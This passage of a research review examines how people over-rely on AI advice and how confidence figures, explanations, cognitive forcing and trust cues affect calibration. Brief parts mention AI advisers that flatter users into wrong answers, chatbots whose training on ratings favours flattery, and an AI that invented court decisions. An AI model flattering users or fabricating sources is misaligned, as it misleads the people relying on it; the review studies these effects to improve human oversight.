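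The researchers chose these questions because the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got them wrong almost every time. The results therefore don't show how often AI misleads people in ordinary use. The newer models GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash all failed the hardest question but often got the others right.

In some conditions, participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. The table shows how often people declined to answer.

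| Experiment | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1a: live chatbot, on request | 36% | 6% |
| 1b: prewritten wrong answers, on request | 44% | 3% |
| 2: on request, no money at stake | 17% | 1% |
| 2: on request, money at stake | 21% | 2% |
| 3: on request, no money at stake | 32% | 2% |
| 3: on request, money at stake | 41% | 8% |
| 4: shown automatically, no money at stake | 35% | 1% |
| 4: shown automatically, money at stake | 39% | 7% |

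The effect was about as large when the advice appeared automatically as when people had to ask for it. This matters because search engines and writing tools increasingly show AI answers that users didn't ask for.

In the second experiment, participants also rated their confidence in each answer. With no money at stake, using AI raised their average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100, even though the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%.

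Money made people more careful, but they still answered far too often. In the second experiment, they asked for advice on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4, and 17% of their answers were correct instead of 10%. With equal gains and losses, it pays to answer only if the chance of being right is above 50%. Participants with AI were right far less often than that, but declined to answer only 2% of the time.

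The drop in "I don't know" answers may have been sensible delegation, even though the advice was usually wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the wrong advice rules this out, but whether delegation is sensible depends on what a person could know at the time, and participants may have had good experiences with other chatbots. Someone who reasonably expected the advice to be right 70% of the time should have answered, even with money at stake. The experiments do show that people extended their trust to obscure questions on which this model was very unreliable, which Lee and See would call poor functional specificity.

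The paper has not yet been peer reviewed. Capraro told IBM Think that people usually move only partway toward a human adviser's opinion, whereas these participants seemed to outsource the judgement altogether. But the published comparisons are between people with and without AI, so they don't show whether wrong advice from a human would have a similar effect. The experiments also didn't test whether uncertainty labels or links to sources would make people more willing to say "I don't know".

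### Confidence in one's own answers

People have to decide whether to use their own answer or the AI's, so they need to judge their own ability as well as the AI's. Cheatle and Banks (2026) make this point in *Accurate but Not Confident or Confident but Not Accurate?* and report that handing over mental work to an AI makes people's confidence less well calibrated.

PsyPost's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* describes a study that similarly found that participants who used a chatbot were highly confident in both their right and wrong answers. Most copied questions into the chat and accepted the output with little checking. The researchers suggest that an instant, articulate explanation can give people the illusion that they understand something themselves.

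A person's own confidence can also move toward the confidence an AI displays. In the 2023 reanalysis by Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, the higher the AI's confidence was, the more people's confidence rose. This is reasonable if the AI has information they lack, but it makes their confidence less useful as a separate check. If Wilson is 50% sure of an answer, sees "90% confident" and becomes 85% sure, her 85% mostly reflects the chatbot's estimate. Someone who treated her agreement as a second opinion would count the same evidence twice.

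The effect would be more serious if it persisted into later decisions. In the methods that fit an AI's figure to the user's confidence, the user reports her confidence before she sees the figure, so that figure can't influence her report. But this wouldn't help if weeks of confident advice had already made her more sure of herself in general, and developers would then have to recalibrate the figures with newer data.

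### How often people check in everyday use

People in experiments know that researchers are studying their decisions. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, instead analysed real chatbot conversations that users had shared publicly or agreed to contribute to research. They used a language model to classify users' replies to each answer. In 368,644 cases, the user was replying to a claim or recommendation they could have checked.

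In 28.7% of these replies, the user questioned the answer. Some asked for evidence or confirmation ("Are you sure?"), and others disputed the answer or offered a correction. In the rest, the user continued without questioning it.

The share of chatbot answers that people check could be lower than 28.7%, because the analysis leaves out every answer that got no reply, including those that people read and acted on straight away. It could also be higher, because the records don't show whether people searched the web or asked a friend. In the survey by Warren and colleagues, those who verified answers mainly searched elsewhere or inspected sources. Asking the chatbot "Are you sure?" is a weak check, since the reply comes from the system that may have made the mistake.

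Many answers sounded well sourced but gave users no source to open. About 32% of the answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address. The 32% figure is probably too high, because in a small audit only about two-thirds of the passages flagged by the software were real appeals to authority. The records may also have lost some links that users saw on screen, which would make the 1.3% figure too low.

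When an answer expressed uncertainty, the odds that the user would ask for support instead of accepting it were only about 10% higher. The small pilot by Sohn and colleagues found a much larger effect on whether people opened sources, but opening sources is a different kind of checking, and people in a laboratory may have more patience for it.

Questioning was concentrated in certain conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant replies, users questioned about 70% or more of the answers. These conversations were more common among requests for technical help than among requests for help with writing, perhaps because a mistake is obvious when code doesn't run.

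The data also roughly indicate whether one dispute leads to another. Users disputed an answer 35% of the time if they had disputed the previous one, compared with 10% if they had accepted it. When Biswas and Lin shuffled the order of the replies within each conversation, about 18 of the 25 percentage points remained, so most of the difference comes from some conversations containing more disputes throughout. The rest could reflect trust lost after a mistake, or users repeating an objection that the chatbot hadn't dealt with.

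### When the system changes

Experience is a good guide only while the system stays much the same. Companies often update the model behind a chatbot, and the new one may be better at some tasks and worse at others. The name and the text box may stay the same, so users have little reason to reassess it.

Suppose a user has checked 100 of a chatbot's answers and found 95 right. An update then lowers its accuracy on her questions to 75%. After 20 more answers, 15 of them right, the chatbot's overall average is still 92%. If she counted only the latest 20, she would get 75%, but such a small sample can easily be ten points too high or too low by chance. She has to choose between reacting slowly to real changes and overreacting to chance.

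An experiment by Colombatto and Fleming shows that people's impressions of an algorithm can last after its accuracy changes. Its 57 participants first watched two algorithms, one right 79% of the time and the other 54%, and saw whether each choice was correct. The researchers then made both algorithms 65% accurate and stopped giving feedback. People still thought the formerly better algorithm was more confident, by 59 to 55. The gap seemed to narrow as they watched, but the evidence for this was weak (p = 0.055). The experiment measured how confident the algorithms seemed, not whether people would follow them, so it only suggests what might happen with a real update.

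People can also be too slow to trust an improved system. Someone who learned from using Step 3.5 Flash that chatbots can't answer questions about details in films would now reject many correct answers from GPT-5.5.

Developers could tell users when a model has changed and which tasks the change affects. They would also have to update any figures based on the old model's record. For example, a display of accuracy on similar cases would be misleading if its decision tree had learned from the old model's mistakes. Until developers have collected enough new cases, the display could show no figure or mark the old one as coming from an earlier version.

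## Explanations and prompts to reflect, compared with confidence displays

Users can learn from a confidence figure how likely an answer is to be wrong, but not what might be wrong with it. Many designers have therefore tried showing the reasons for an answer, so that users can judge it for themselves. Others slow users down, for example by asking them to give their own answer before they see the AI's.

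### When an explanation helps people check

Fok and Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. They compare two explanations that highlight text. In one, an AI gives Ulm as Albert Einstein's birthplace and highlights the sentence in a trusted source that names the town, so the user can confirm the answer by reading that sentence. In the other, the AI wrongly classes a film review as positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects. The praise is real, but the review ends by calling the film terrible. The user has to read the whole review to find this out, which is the task the AI was supposed to help with.

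The highlighting in the film review may accurately show what influenced the model. Fok and Weld think this accuracy matters little for a single decision, because a model can have a plausible reason for a wrong answer. It can also give a bad reason for a right answer, and people may then reject the answer. *What did my car say?* (2025), a simulated driving study with 232 people, found that errors in a self-driving car's explanations lowered people's ratings of its driving, even though the driving was identical.

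Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat checking as a choice about effort. People can accept an answer at no cost, or they can spend effort on verifying it or doing the task themselves. In a simplified version, where a check always catches a mistake, checking is worthwhile if:

cost of checking < chance the answer is wrong × cost of acting on a wrong answer

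Suppose Wilson thinks an answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, and she would lose four hours by acting on a wrong answer. Checking is then worth up to 12 minutes of her time. She will sensibly accept the answer if checking means reading a medical guideline for half an hour, but she will check if the explanation takes her straight to the relevant sentence. A confidence display can also change her decision by showing that this answer has a 25% chance of being wrong. Checking is then worth up to an hour, so she should read the guideline.

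Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the argument in five experiments with 731 people, who solved mazes with the help of a simulated AI. On harder mazes, explanations reduced over-reliance compared with the AI's answer alone, but on easy mazes they didn't. Over-reliance also fell when the explanations were easier to understand and when people were paid more for right answers.

Mazes are an unusually favourable case, because following a highlighted path is much easier than finding one. Fok and Weld note that even then, the check can confirm an answer but can't refute it, because if the highlighted path runs through a wall, there may still be another way out. They also expect that if people had to choose the nearest of three exits, a path to one exit wouldn't help much, but paths to all three would.

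Fok and Weld sorted 29 tasks from earlier studies by whether the explanations let people verify the AI's answer. In all five tasks where they did, people with AI outperformed both people alone and AI alone. The same happened in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three, people with AI did so even without explanations. This fits Fok and Weld's theory well, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because they classified the explanations themselves, presumably knowing the results.

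### When an explanation only persuades

Many earlier studies used an AI that was much more accurate than the participants, so anything that made people trust it more raised their scores. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) instead used questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. The study recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer law-school admission questions.

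On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and the AI scored 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence scored 89%. Those who also saw highlighted words as an explanation scored 88%. Explanations made no significant difference on the other two tasks either.

On the beer reviews and law-school questions, people who saw explanations accepted the AI's answer more often whether or not it was right, so they did better when it was right and worse when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, people with explanations did better when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could spot its mistakes on that task anyway.

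Everyone who had AI help in this experiment saw a confidence figure. The results therefore show that explanations added nothing to confidence figures, but they don't show how much the figures helped. The small income experiment by Zhang and colleagues also found no clear benefit from explanations.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* compared explanations of an AI's verdict, explanations of its uncertainty and no explanation. People were about equally confident in their decisions in all three cases. They were slightly more confident when the AI's certainty was high.

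### Visual puzzles and law-school questions

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that the value of an explanation depended on the task. In their first experiment, 27 university students chose the shape that completed a visual pattern. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, and could revise their choice at each step. The explanation made students more confident but not more accurate. Accuracy rose from 37% to 50% after they saw the AI's answer and was 49% after the explanation. Confidence barely changed when the answer appeared (3.66 to 3.61 out of 5) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation.

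Two larger experiments compared different displays, with 20 students per group. Each student answered ten hard questions, and the AI was wrong on four of them. The table shows how often students followed the AI's right answers and how often they replaced its wrong answers with right ones.

| Task and display | Followed right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles, explanation by a language model | 84.2% | 16.2% | about 57% |
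| Visual puzzles, probability for each option | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Law-school questions, answer alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Law-school questions, explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Law-school questions, explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Law-school questions, probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On the visual puzzles, the gap between 16.2% and 37.5% comes from small counts, 13 corrections out of 80 compared with 30 out of 80. A test across all four groups with AI help found no significant difference (p = 0.055). Final accuracy didn't differ significantly between these groups either.

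Cohen, Feng and Bloch made stronger claims in the abstract of an earlier version. They wrote that explanations "substantially suppress users' ability to recover from AI errors" and that displaying probabilities led to significantly higher accuracy and more corrections. They dropped both claims from the latest version.

A larger study might still find a real difference, since this one had only 20 people per group. But this design couldn't show that the display caused it, because the explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the probabilities came from a network trained on this kind of puzzle. The researchers also chose the puzzles separately for each group, so that each model would be wrong on exactly four. The puzzles one model got wrong may have been easier for students than the ones the other got wrong.

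Students didn't fully use the information in the probabilities. Cohen and colleagues calculated that accuracy would have been 69.5% instead of 60.5% if the AI's answer had counted whenever its top option led the next by more than 10 percentage points, and the student's answer otherwise.

On the law-school questions, people who saw explanations by ChatGPT-5 were significantly more accurate than those who saw any other display, and they were the only group to beat the AI's own accuracy of 60%. This may be because the researchers had asked ChatGPT-5 to comment on every option, which, like showing the paths to all three exits, lets people compare the alternatives even when the AI recommends the wrong one. Cohen and colleagues also suggest that verbal explanations suit verbal problems better than visual ones.

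The probabilities were unlikely to help on this task, because ChatGPT-5 often reported very high confidence in wrong answers. The experiment therefore shows that a good explanation can be more useful than a poor confidence figure, but not how it would compare with a good confidence figure. The evidence on corrections is also less certain than the evidence on accuracy, because the paper gives identical test results for both, probably by a copying error.

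### Confidence and explanations in a trivia tournament

In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied people who knew their task well and wanted to win. They paired 23 experienced trivia players with 16 AI agents in a tournament. In one part of the game, each team gave an answer, saw two agents' answers, each with a confidence figure and an explanation, and then gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%, compared with 59.4% for an agent picked at random.

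Confidence figures played little part in this success. A researcher watched recordings of the games and noted why teams revised their answers. Agreement with the agents accounted for 54.8% of decisions, the players' own knowledge for 35.0%, explanations for 4.4%, and confidence figures for 2.2%. Decisions based on confidence were right only 52.3% of the time.

That figure is probably based on few decisions, and the setting put confidence displays at a disadvantage. Different people had built the agents, so 90% from one agent didn't mean the same as 90% from another. When a question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine, one agent answered carbon with 93% confidence and the other correctly answered nitrogen with 87%. Confidence scores from a single well-calibrated system might have been more useful.

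Explanations helped most when they pointed to evidence. Teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation cited specific clues from the question. In one case, one of two agents agreed with the team's answer at 95% confidence, while the other gave a different answer at 80%. The players trusted the second agent's citation more and switched to its answer, which was right.

Players weren't good judges of explanations in general. The best predictors of an agent's correctness were coherent reasoning and an understanding of the question in its explanation. Players relied more on surface features, such as whether the explanation contained quotes. Only grounding in evidence was among the top six predictors for both correctness and players' choices.

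These results are correlations, and agents that cited clues may also have been better or had easier questions. The recorded reasons may not be fully reliable either, because Gor and colleagues report both that decisions based on agreement were always right and that teams sometimes gave up a right answer when both agents agreed on a wrong one.

In another part of the game, agents could answer without the team's approval unless the team had muted them. Teams couldn't read an explanation before deciding whether to mute an agent, and they relied mainly on its recent accuracy. Gor and colleagues estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting agents than they would have by leaving them active. For this kind of delegation, a visible track record may be more useful than an explanation of each answer.

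### Making people think first

A checkable explanation helps only if people read it. *Cognitive forcing* interrupts a decision so that people have to think before they accept an answer. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to catch mistakes.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forms of it. The 199 participants saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one. A simulated AI suggested replacements, with an explanation, and identified the right ingredient in 75% of meals. Depending on the design, participants had to do one of the following:

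- click a button to see the AI's suggestion
- make their own choice first, then decide whether to change it
- wait 30 seconds for the suggestion

The comparison groups saw the suggestion and explanation straight away, and one of them also saw the AI's confidence when it was unsure. When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, these groups followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people with cognitive forcing. Cognitive forcing also raised the share who found the right ingredient in these cases from 8% to 27%. People with no AI found it in 49% of the same cases, so forcing removed only part of the harm from bad advice.

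Across all meals, participants with forcing found the right ingredient 57% of the time, compared with 56% for the comparison groups, which isn't a significant difference. These averages imply that forcing made people less accurate when the AI was right, at about 67% compared with 72%.

Adding the confidence figure to the explanation didn't significantly improve results. This is a weak test of confidence displays, though, because the figure appeared only when the AI was unsure and participants also had an explanation.

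Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 out of 5). They also rated them slightly lower for trust and for how much they would like to use them, but these differences weren't significant. Buçinca and colleagues describe a trade-off in which people least liked the designs that helped them most. They base this on correlations between individuals' ratings and their performance, which could also arise because people who distrusted the AI to begin with were less likely to follow its mistakes.

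On the full task of choosing both the ingredient to replace and its replacement, forcing significantly improved performance when the AI was wrong, but only among people who enjoy effortful thinking. The people who most need a push to think may therefore benefit least.

#### Newer tests with language models

Requiring users to answer first makes less sense when the task is to write a report, because they would have to do the work they wanted to hand over. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) instead asked people questions about the AI's plan before they reviewed its draft. The 214 participants answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, about what would happen if a step changed, about both, or about neither.

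The questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without increasing mental effort, but participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful. Asking both kinds didn't help more and may have been worse. The experiment had no group with a confidence display, so it doesn't show whether questions or confidence displays work better.

A system can also turn its own assessment into a question. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites research in which people judged information better when given such questions than when given a causal explanation or no feedback. It also notes that researchers don't seem to have tested cognitive forcing against manipulative chatbots in longer conversations.

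### Choosing and combining the tools

Users sometimes have to act on an answer before they can verify it, such as a prediction that a borrower will repay a loan. An explanation may persuade them, but it can't show them whether the answer is right. A confidence figure is then probably more useful, provided it tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. An explanation is likely to help more when it points to evidence users can inspect quickly, such as a sentence in a guideline or the steps of a short argument.

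Cognitive forcing makes the most sense when mistakes are costly and users know enough to form their own view. A pharmacist could usefully write down her own answer about a drug interaction before seeing the AI's, whereas Wilson would often be guessing.

The evidence for combining tools is mixed. Bansal and colleagues tried "adaptive" explanations, which gave reasons for the AI's answer and, when its confidence was low, also for the main alternative. People agreed with the AI less often in these low-confidence cases, but their final answers weren't significantly more accurate. People who became suspicious of the AI's answer still had to solve the problem themselves.

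The puzzle experiment by Poelitz and colleagues had more encouraging results. People who saw both precise descriptions and accurately placed hedges detected errors about as well as people who could see the AI's board. They could check the descriptions, and the hedges indicated when to do so. But a real system couldn't place its hedges so accurately.

A product could also ask for the user's own answer only when the model's confidence is low. Under the checking calculation, extra effort is most likely to be worthwhile in those cases, and users could accept most other answers quickly. None of these experiments tested such a design. It would also miss any mistake the model made with high confidence. Cohen and colleagues point out that users would still need an explanation or other evidence for those mistakes.

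## How people infer trustworthiness from cues

By the time Wilson reads a confidence figure, she has seen a company's logo, a tidy page and a fluent answer, and a colleague may have told her that the chatbot is good. She can take any of these as a cue to how much to trust it. Schlicker and colleagues list many more cues, including the user manual, the system's response time and a blue-screen crash.

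People notice some cues that have little to do with accuracy. Liao and Sundar (2022), in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, cite a survey of 2,500 web users, who mentioned a site's "design look" more often than any other cue.

The more weight people give to such cues, the less a confidence figure can change their impression of an answer. Suppose Wilson's impression, on a scale from 0 to 100, is a weighted average in which the quality of the writing counts for 50%, the company's reputation for 30% and the confidence figure for 20%. If the figure drops from 90 to 50, her impression falls by only 8 points. This may be one reason the indicators Warren and colleagues tested had such small effects.

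### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Mayer and colleagues named three qualities that make a person or organisation seem trustworthy. *Ability* is skill in a particular domain. *Benevolence* is wanting to do good to the trusting person, apart from any profit motive. *Integrity* is keeping to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable.

It isn't obvious what it would mean for a chatbot to want to do good, so Liao and Sundar judge a model's benevolence by the purposes people created it for, and its integrity by whether its way of reaching a decision suits the user's goal. The table suggests what each quality could mean for a health chatbot and for the company behind it.

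| Quality | The chatbot | The company |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | It answers this user's kind of question correctly | It can find and fix the model's mistakes |
| Benevolence | Its developers built it to help patients, not to sell them supplements | It would rather lose a customer than keep her from a doctor she needs |
| Integrity | It bases its answers on sound medical evidence | It keeps its privacy promises and admits failures |

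A company can have one of these qualities without the others. For example, it might protect users' data scrupulously but have a poor model. Users may not distinguish between the qualities, however. Liao and Sundar suggest this could explain why, in some studies, transparency features raised trust in models that people shouldn't have relied on. The features may have improved people's opinion of the developers' intentions or the model's process without providing any information about the model's ability.

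Questionnaires can also blur these distinctions. Schlicker and colleagues criticise a widely used trust scale for including the statement "I am familiar with the system", because people can trust a system they have never used.

### The MATCH model

Liao and Sundar's MATCH model describes how people come to judge an AI model whose qualities they can't see. The letters stand for model, affordances, trustworthiness, cues and heuristics. *Affordances* are the features through which people perceive and use a system, and Liao and Sundar divide them into three kinds:

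- content that the AI generates, such as a diagnosis
- transparency features, such as accuracy figures, explanations and documentation
- interaction features, such as the chat window, the visual design, the settings and other people's ratings

Users can process cues carefully or quickly. One user might compare an AI's explanation with what she knows about the subject, while another applies a *heuristic*, or rule of thumb, such as "it can explain itself, so it must be capable". People tend to use heuristics when they lack the knowledge, time or motivation to process cues carefully.

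Some heuristics are sound, depending on who uses them. For example, people tend to think an AI is more capable when it agrees with them. Suppose an AI gets 80% of yes/no questions right, a doctor gets 90% right, and their errors are independent. When they agree, the chance that they are right is:

(0.8 × 0.9) ÷ (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) = 97%

The doctor should therefore trust the AI's answer more when it matches her own. But if someone is only guessing, and so is right half the time, her agreement leaves the chance that the AI is right at 80%, and she would be wrong to feel reassured by it.

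Liao and Sundar apply the model to HealthChecker, an imaginary app that suggests diagnoses and sends them to the patient's doctor for comment. They rate how likely each cue is to produce well-calibrated trust in a typical patient and a typical doctor.

| Cue | Patient | Doctor |
|---|---|---|
| The suggested diagnosis | Low | High |
| Accuracy and fairness figures | Medium | Medium |
| An explanation of the diagnosis | Low | High |
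| Documentation, including a certificate from the company's review board | High | High |
| A choice of which personal data to share | Medium to high | Medium |
| Doctors' ratings of the app's diagnoses | High | Not applicable |

A doctor can check an AI's diagnosis against her own knowledge, but a patient may assume that machines are reliable. Liao and Sundar propose showing the patient how uncertain the diagnosis is, along with other possible diagnoses. They add that he might misread numerical uncertainty, so designers would have to test this remedy too.

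These ratings come from reasoning and earlier research, because nobody has built the app. The patient's high rating for documentation looks generous. Liao and Sundar expect him to skim the documentation and rely on the certificate as a sign of authority, which they consider reasonable. But the review board belongs to the company, which has an interest in approving its own product.

### Cues that are cheap to fake

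According to Liao and Sundar, a good cue must be truthful, be relevant to the model's qualities, and lead its intended users to well-calibrated trust. Users have difficulty judging truthfulness because a company with a poor model has an incentive to imitate a company with a good one. Liao and Sundar therefore recommend "expensive" cues, an idea from signalling theory, in which a signal is reliable if those who lack the advertised quality would find it too difficult to send.

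Suppose two companies offer tax advice from chatbots, one of which is 99% accurate and the other 80%. Promising to pay customers $100 for every wrong answer would attract enough business to earn either company an extra $5 per answer. The promise would cost the accurate company $1 per answer and the other company $20, so only the accurate company would gain by making it. If both companies could instead earn the extra $5 with an elegant redesign that cost $1 per answer, both would pay for it, and customers couldn't tell from the design which chatbot was more accurate.

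Liao and Sundar define expensive cues more loosely than the theory does. They count any investment that a developer must make to present a cue believably, and they treat the app's data choices and its system for doctors' ratings as expensive. But expense protects users only when the cue costs more for a worse system, and a settings page could cost the same to build whether the company's model is good or bad. Liao and Sundar also acknowledge that smaller companies may be unable to afford expensive cues, which could disadvantage them even if their models are good.

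A confidence figure is easy to fake. Developers can print "95% confident" beside any answer, and users can't see whether anyone has tested the figure. Inflating the figures hurts developers only if users, or someone acting for them, can compare the figures with what turns out to be true.

Chatbots can also easily appeal to authority without giving a source. In the chatbot conversations that Biswas and Lin analysed, answers that mentioned research or experts were hardly more likely than others to contain a web address (the correlation was 0.03). Biswas and Lin warn against transparency scores that reward such mentions, because a company could then raise its score by having its chatbot mention experts more often. Even a precise reference can be fake. In the US case *Mata v. Avianca*, the court sanctioned lawyers who had submitted court decisions that an AI had invented.

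Developers can also make any system seem friendly or human, whatever its abilities. Schlicker and colleagues note that human-like design can raise trust even though it may be unrelated to how trustworthy the system is. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which advisers tried to talk people into particular answers, and flattery was the strategy most closely associated with success. This is a correlation, so flattery may not have caused the success. A company could end up with a flattering chatbot without intending to deceive anyone. If the people who rate a model's answers enjoy flattery, training on their ratings will tend to produce more of it.

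### Trustworthy for whom?

MATCH treats trustworthiness mainly as something the model has. In their Trustworthiness Assessment Model, Schlicker and colleagues also make it depend on the standards of the person judging the system, which they compare to a checklist. *Actual trustworthiness* is the checklist as someone with perfect knowledge of the system would fill it in. *Perceived trustworthiness* is the checklist as the person herself fills it in, with a tick where she thinks the system meets a standard, a cross where she thinks it doesn't, and a blank where she can't tell.

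In one of their examples, two people, one with light skin and one with dark skin, want a skin-cancer classifier to be at least 90% accurate on melanoma. The classifier is 95% accurate on light skin and 80% accurate on dark skin, so it meets the standard for the first person but not for the second.

An overall figure would hide this difference in accuracy. If 80% of the photographs in the company's test showed light skin, the company could truthfully advertise an accuracy of 92% (0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 80%). Both people would then tick the box, one of them wrongly.

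People can also judge the same performance by different standards. A novice might accept a diagnostic system that is 85% accurate because it does better than she would, while an expert might require 95%. As the novice gains skill and raises her standard, the system becomes less trustworthy for her even though it hasn't changed.

Schlicker and colleagues say that four conditions determine how accurately someone judges a system:

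- *Relevance*: the cue has to go along with the quality in question. Accuracy on dark skin is highly relevant to a person with dark skin, and the popularity of the brand much less so.
- *Availability*: the person has to be able to get the cue. She can't use a figure for dark skin if the company never measured or published one.
- *Detection*: she has to notice it. Many people will miss a figure that the company has put behind a faint link.
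- *Utilisation*: she has to interpret it correctly and give it the right weight. For example, people tend to give more weight to early errors than to later ones.

A cue can also become less relevant, for example when a virus mutates and a system that detects it becomes less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues suggest putting an expiry date on some cues, such as performance figures.

A person can use every available cue well and still reach the wrong conclusion. If the company published only the 92% figure, someone with dark skin would have good reason to think the classifier met her standard. Schlicker and colleagues would call her assessment *justified* but not *accurate*. Publishing separate figures for each skin type would help her, but teaching her to read accuracy figures wouldn't.

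### What limits accuracy: an equation

Schlicker and colleagues drew on the psychologist Egon Brunswik's *lens model*, in which people can judge a hidden quality only from imperfect cues. The lens model equation comes from earlier research on judgement, and *A Meta-Analysis of Judgment Achievement as Defined by the Lens Model Equation* credits it to Tucker (1964).

Suppose someone estimates how accurate each of 50 chatbots is from cues such as brand, writing style and confidence figures. As *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained* describes, researchers fit two linear models to the same cues. One predicts the chatbots' true accuracy, and the other predicts the person's estimates. The equation is:

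r = G × Re × Rs + C × √((1 − Re²) × (1 − Rs²))

- r is the correlation between the person's estimates and the truth, which measures how accurate she is.
- Re is how closely the cues track the truth when they have the best possible weights.
- Rs is how closely the model of her estimates fits them, or roughly how consistently she applies her own weights.
- G is the correlation between the two models' predictions, which measures how well her weights match the best ones.
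- C is the correlation between the parts of the truth and of her estimates that the two models miss. It is positive if she picks up on something useful that the models leave out.

Re roughly corresponds to the relevance and availability of cues. G corresponds to their detection and utilisation, because a person gives no weight to a cue she doesn't notice.

If Re is 0.9, Rs is 0.8, G is 0.5 and C is 0, her accuracy is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.36. The table shows her accuracy when one of these values changes and the others stay the same.

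| Change | Accuracy (r) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.36 |
| Perfect cues (Re = 1) | 0.40 |
| Perfect consistency (Rs = 1) | 0.45 |
| Better weighting (G = 0.9) | 0.65 |

In this example the cues are already good, so making them perfect adds little. Most of the loss comes from how she weights them.

Even the small gain from perfect cues depends on her using them. If developers add a confidence figure that supplies everything the other cues miss, but she ignores it, her estimates don't change and her accuracy stays at 0.36. In the equation, Re rises to 1 but G falls to 0.45, because her weights are now further from the best ones.

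Research on other kinds of judgement gives an idea of realistic accuracy values. In a meta-analysis of 29 studies with 1,032 people, average accuracy was 0.42, ranging from 0.22 in psychology to 0.58 in some other professions. In a 1955 study described by the Brunswik Society (2025), ten clinical psychologists estimated the IQs of 78 patients from four features of the patients' responses to inkblots, with a median accuracy of 0.47.

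Weighting cues was also the problem in a study of nurses, *The effect of improving task representativeness on capturing nurses' risk assessment judgements*. The nurses judged patients' risk less accurately in realistic physical simulations than from written cases. They were equally consistent in both settings, but in the simulations the weights they gave to cues were further from the best ones. If the same is true when people judge AI, they may use a confidence figure less well in a busy clinic than in an online experiment.

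The equation has limits as a measure of trust calibration. It uses correlations, so someone who overestimates every chatbot by 20 percentage points gets the same score as someone who makes no such error. It also assumes that people combine cues roughly linearly, while Schlicker and colleagues expect that a single cue, or the order in which cues appear, can change a judgement a lot. A low G shows that a person's weights are poor, but not how the person arrived at them.

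### Diagnosing a display that failed

The four conditions can help designers find out what went wrong with a display. For example, in the medical experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, red shading on uncertain words led people to accept more of both the right and the wrong answers.

The shading was available, since it appeared in the answer itself, and people's complaints about it suggest they detected it. Relevance is the more likely problem, because the shading came from token probabilities, which reflect phrasing as well as fact. In the coding experiment by Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, highlighting helped only when it was based on people's edits rather than token probabilities, which suggests that the benefit depended on what was highlighted.

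People also seem to have misused the shading, since marking doubt shouldn't make them accept more answers. They may have assumed that someone had checked the unshaded words, or that a system that marks uncertain words must be careful. But training them to pay more attention to the shading would probably have led them to reject right answers as well as wrong ones, so developers would first have to find a signal that tracks mistakes.

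### Which parts have researchers tested?

MATCH and the Trustworthiness Assessment Model are conceptual, and neither paper reports an experiment. Later studies have mostly used the second model as a framework. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) uses it to describe how people judge automated investment advice. *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (2025) uses it to compare how students and staff see their university's chatbot and ChatGPT, but states that it doesn't test the model's mechanisms experimentally.

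The evidence on individual cues is better. Experiments by Colombatto and Fleming, for example, show that people take a quick choice as a sign of confidence. Liao and Sundar recommend testing whether a cue leads to calibrated trust by varying the quality of the AI and checking whether trust changes with it.

In an experiment close to this, Jones and colleagues had 420 students answer reasoning questions and then gave them an AI assistant's advice on five of them. On the first four, the assistant recommended either all right answers or all wrong answers. On the fifth, it always recommended a wrong answer to a question that the student had got right, with an average confidence of 95%. Some students discussed each question with the assistant, while others saw only a one-line hint. Half of the students learned the right answer after each question. The table shows how often students switched to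 the assistant's wrong answer on the fifth question.

| | Assistant had always been right | Assistant had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, answers revealed | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, answers not revealed | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, answers revealed | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, answers not revealed | 19% | 16% |

The assistant's record affected students' trust only if they found out the right answers. Among students who didn't, trust in the good and bad assistants didn't differ significantly, even though one had been right every time and the other never. This fits the claim that a relevant cue has to be available. The study also illustrates how a judgement can be justified but inaccurate. It was reasonable to believe an assistant that had been right four times out of four, but two-thirds of those who had discussed the questions with it ended up with a wrong answer.

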